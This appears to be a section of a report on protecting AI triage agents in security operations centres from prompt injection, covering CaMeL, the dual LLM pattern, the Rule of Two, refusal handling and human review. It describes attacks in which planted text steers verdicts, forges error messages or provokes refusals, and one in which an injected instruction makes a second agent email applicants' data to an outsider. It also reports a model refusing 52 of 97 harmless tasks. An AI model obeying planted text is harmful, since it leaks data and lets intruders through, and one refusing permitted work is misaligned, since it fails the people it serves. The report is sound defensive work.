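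In their example of a bug-fixing agent, a quarantined model reads a public bug report and returns the type of bug, the number of the suspect file and the relevant lines. A planning model that has not seen the report writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has seen it picks one by number, and the privileged agent carries out that plan. Planted text in the report could make the judge pick the worst plan, but it could not add a backdoor to any of them.

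No attack succeeded against this agent or two others, one for shopping and one for scheduling. Jacob and colleagues say the agents kept "strong, non-trivial utility", although the agent that repairs the bug never reads the user's explanation of it. Their study excludes attacks that only feed the model false information.

In malware triage, a quarantined model could read a script and answer two questions: whether it opens a network connection and whether it runs downloaded code. Ordinary software would raise an alert if both answers were yes. This design would protect the rest of the SOC from text planted in the script, which could not make the system send an email or close a different alert. It would not protect the verdict on the script itself, because the text could make the model answer no to both questions. In the Watchtower experiment, false claims of authority changed a third of the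 labels even when the model had to choose from fixed answers.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar weakness in a tool for screening job applications. A separate model scores each résumé, so hidden text in one can raise that applicant's score but can't lower anyone else's. They note that an applicant could also get a higher score with a better-looking résumé. A SOC can't accept this weakness as readily, because an attacker who gets one malicious file cleared has succeeded.

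### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the two-model design to tasks with many steps. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and applies it to a SOC. An analyst there might, for example, ask an agent to examine the latest alert and isolate the affected computer if the alert is real.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program for the whole task.
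2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the alert.
3. When the program needs something from the alert's text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which returns a value such as the computer's name.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a security policy before every tool call.

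Planted text in the alert can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the alert. But it can still change a value and cause the wrong computer to be isolated, much as LevelBlue's planted text put the name PAYROLL into a summary. A policy can prevent this by rejecting any computer name that came from the quarantined model. The program would then need to get the name from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the sensor that raised the alert.

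The verdict is harder to protect. The program contains one path that isolates the computer and another that does nothing, and planted text can lead the quarantined model to call the alert false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker influences which permitted path the interpreter follows without adding anything to the program. CaMeL can stop an attacker from making a triage agent do something outside its program, but it can't ensure that the agent recognises an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar defence on a formally verified interpreter, also reports gaps in CaMeL's protections.

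#### Security and cost in tests

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. The paper warns that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the test set and that the model could still fail against adaptive attacks.

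CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it.

The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the main agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database and correctly treated it as untrusted, but then pasted it into a message asking a second agent to send it to a colleague. The second agent treated the entire message as its user's request, so it obeyed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A SOC would have the same problem if its triage agent's summary became part of the instructions to a response agent.

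Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message that agents send one another into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but its usefulness fell by another 3.2 points on average.

#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeLoT adds a check between writing the program and running it. It lists the paths the program could take and tests whether each one follows the SOC's rules. For example, an agent must get human approval before isolating a computer, and it must resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can revise the program.

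Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe SOC plans. CaMeLoT rejected all of them, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. They also ran 97 ordinary office tasks without any attack, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51, and the two systems blocked the same 17 legitimate tasks.

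### Simpler design patterns

CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern are examples of two of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The other four are easier to build:

- **Action selector:** the model translates a person's request into one of several prepared commands and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model fixes its list of steps before it reads any untrusted data.
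- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and the harness combines the answers.
- **Context minimisation:** the harness removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it.

The paper bases its case for these patterns on how they are structured and reports no measured success rates. The table gives illustrative examples of the patterns in a SOC.

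| Pattern | Example in a SOC | What planted text could still do | What the SOC would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | An analyst types "isolate laptop 17" and the model picks the command | Nothing, because the model reads no evidence | Any help with analysing evidence |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fetches an alert, looks up the sender and writes a summary | Corrupt the summary | The ability to follow an unexpected lead |
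| Map-reduce | One model call for each log entry, with a yes-or-no answer | Clear the entry that contains it | Connections between entries |
| Context minimisation | The model turns an employee's phishing report into a search, and the harness deletes the report before the model summarises the results | Distort the search | Details from the report that the search left out |

Map-reduce suits triage best, because most alerts and files need a separate verdict anyway. Without it, a model that reads 50 log entries together could apply a false statement in one entry to the other 49. But an intrusion may become visible only when someone connects several harmless-looking entries, so the SOC would need other software to look for such patterns.

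### The Rule of Two and least privilege

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test for an agent's permissions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrusted input.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

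An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

An AI analyst always reads input that an attacker may have written (property A). A malware scanner can give up access to sensitive data (B) by running on an isolated machine with no customer data or passwords. An agent that reads internal logs has that access, so it has to give up the ability to act without approval (C) and only write recommendations. An agent that reads those logs and closes alerts without approval has all three properties, which breaks the rule.

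A designer can easily misjudge C, because a system can change things even when its model has no tools, for example if the harness automatically closes every alert the model labels benign. Meta also says the rule does not cover less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. In a SOC, that misinformation may be the verdict that lets an intruder continue. Meta presents the rule without measurements of how much it reduces attacks.

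Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A triage agent could be allowed to raise an alert's priority but not to close the alert or edit detection rules. A response agent could be allowed to isolate an ordinary laptop for an hour but need approval to isolate a server. These limits would make the damage smaller and easier to undo if planted text misled either agent.

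These limits make the agent less useful. A laptop may return to the network after an hour with the intruder still on it, and an analyst has to finish the work that the agent isn't allowed to do.

### Rules for refusals and benign verdicts

A security tool also needs rules for handling the model's answer. ESET recommends further checks when the model returns no output. This covers refusals, which malware authors have tried to provoke with text about weapons, as well as timeouts, garbled answers and files too long for the model to read in full. The harness should record all of these as "not analysed" and send the file to other tools, such as a sandbox or a conventional scanner, before involving an analyst.

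A pipeline should not treat every refusal as proof of an attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack. Sending every refusal straight to a SOC's analysts would also make it easy for attackers to fill their queue.

Gaslight's fake error messages call for a similar check. If a model stops with a report that its access token has expired or the disk is full, the harness can check whether that is true. A false report is good evidence that the file contains planted text.

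ESET also says that no language model should decide alone that code is safe. It recommends comparing results from several models and other kinds of analysis. Because the same false story can mislead several language models, a model that reads a program's text is better paired with a sandbox that records what the program does than with another language model.

Benign verdicts also need stronger evidence than alerts. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific log fields behind any benign judgement, and that it recommend taking no action only when a machine can check the evidence. The harness can confirm that a quoted field exists, but that isn't enough if the attacker wrote it. Suppose the model clears a suspicious request because its user agent field contains a claim that the request is part of an approved test. The harness should look for the test in the SOC's own calendar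 and reject the verdict if the test isn't listed.

Citations are less useful for summaries, because readers can use them to check what the model included but not to find what it left out. Requiring proof would also leave more harmless alerts open, since many have no evidence that a machine can check.

### Letting the model clear alerts or only add them

A simple calculation shows how much the model's authority matters. Suppose a conventional scanner misses 20% of attacks and planted text misleads the model in 35% of cases. The 20% is an assumption, and the 35% is the share of runs in which the best techniques in Talos's tests favoured the attacker. The calculation treats that share as if it were a rate of wrong verdicts.

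Out of 100 attacks, the scanner flags 80 and misses 20. If the model can clear the scanner's alerts, it wrongly clears 35% of the 80, or 28. The SOC then misses 48 attacks (20 + 28), more than twice as many as with the scanner alone.

If the model instead examines every file and may only add alerts, all 80 of the scanner's alerts stay open. The model also catches 13 (65%) of the 20 attacks the scanner missed, so the SOC misses 7.

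The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose the SOC also checks 10,000 harmless files, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of them and the model 2%.

| Design | Attacks missed out of 100 | False alarms from 10,000 harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 20 | 100 |
| Model may clear the scanner's alerts | 48 | 2 |
| Model may only add alerts | 7 | 298 |

At ten minutes each, 298 false alarms would take analysts about 50 hours, while two would take 20 minutes. This difference explains why companies want an agent that closes alerts, and why a SOC with few staff may not have enough analyst time for the safer design. Adding alerts also doesn't shorten the existing queue, and shortening it is the main reason for buying a triage agent.

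The calculation assumes that every attack contains planted text, that the model misses an attack only when that text misleads it, and that the scanner's and the model's errors are independent. If the model also missed 10% of the attacks whose planted text failed to mislead it, the SOC would miss about 53 attacks with clearing and 8 with adding.

The least realistic assumption is that the two tools fail independently. When Choi and colleagues added their false story to malware, Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of the 39 samples it had previously caught, probably because the extra data changed the features it looks for. The same change to a file can therefore defeat both tools. If the model were misled on every attack the scanner missed, letting it add alerts would catch nothing new, and the SOC would miss 20 attacks. Letting it clear alerts would still be worse, with 35 missed. However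 much the tools' misses overlap, a model that can only add alerts can't make the SOC miss an attack the scanner caught, unless analysts are too busy with false alarms to notice it.

As a middle option, a SOC could let the model clear only low-severity alerts, or move doubtful ones down the queue without closing them. It could also require confirmation from a sandbox before an alert closes.

### The limits of human review

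Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person, who may not be a reliable safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Neither source measures how often this happens. In a SOC, an analyst who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a shift has little reason to examine the next one closely.

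A corrupted summary can mislead even an alert reviewer, so the harness should write the approval request itself, naming the exact action and the machine it affects. The request should show the original log entry beside the model's summary and mark the fields an outsider could have written. The reviewer may still miss text encoded in invisible characters.

Checking verdicts at random uses people's time more efficiently than approving every one. In the example where the model clears alerts, an analyst who re-examined a random 10% of the cleared alerts would find about 3 of the 28 attacks the model had wrongly cleared. These checks would come too late to stop many of the attacks, but they would show the SOC that its AI analyst was making dangerous mistakes.

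People also ask for unsafe shortcuts. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, a hurried analyst told the agent to skip the approval and isolate a workstation because of a colleague's suspicion. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. A fixed rule is useful because it still applies when the analyst is in a hurry, but the SOC then needs a safe procedure for real emergencies.

### Special access with fewer refusals

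A model's developer could give approved security teams a version with looser safety limits. That version would refuse fewer legitimate requests, such as explaining malware or discussing an exploit, which would save analysts time.

Looser limits would help against refusal triggers only if they covered the subject the attacker chose. A model permitted to discuss malware might still refuse a script whose comment asks about nuclear weapons. Looser limits also would not help a model recognise a false claim, and the verdict matters most in triage.

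A model that readily writes exploits for its operator may also write one in response to planted text, which could make a misled agent more dangerous. The SOC should therefore give it fewer tools and keep it away from passwords and production systems. Small organisations might not qualify for special access to such a model, and those that did could lose it if the developer changed its rules. Their harnesses would still need a way to handle refusals.
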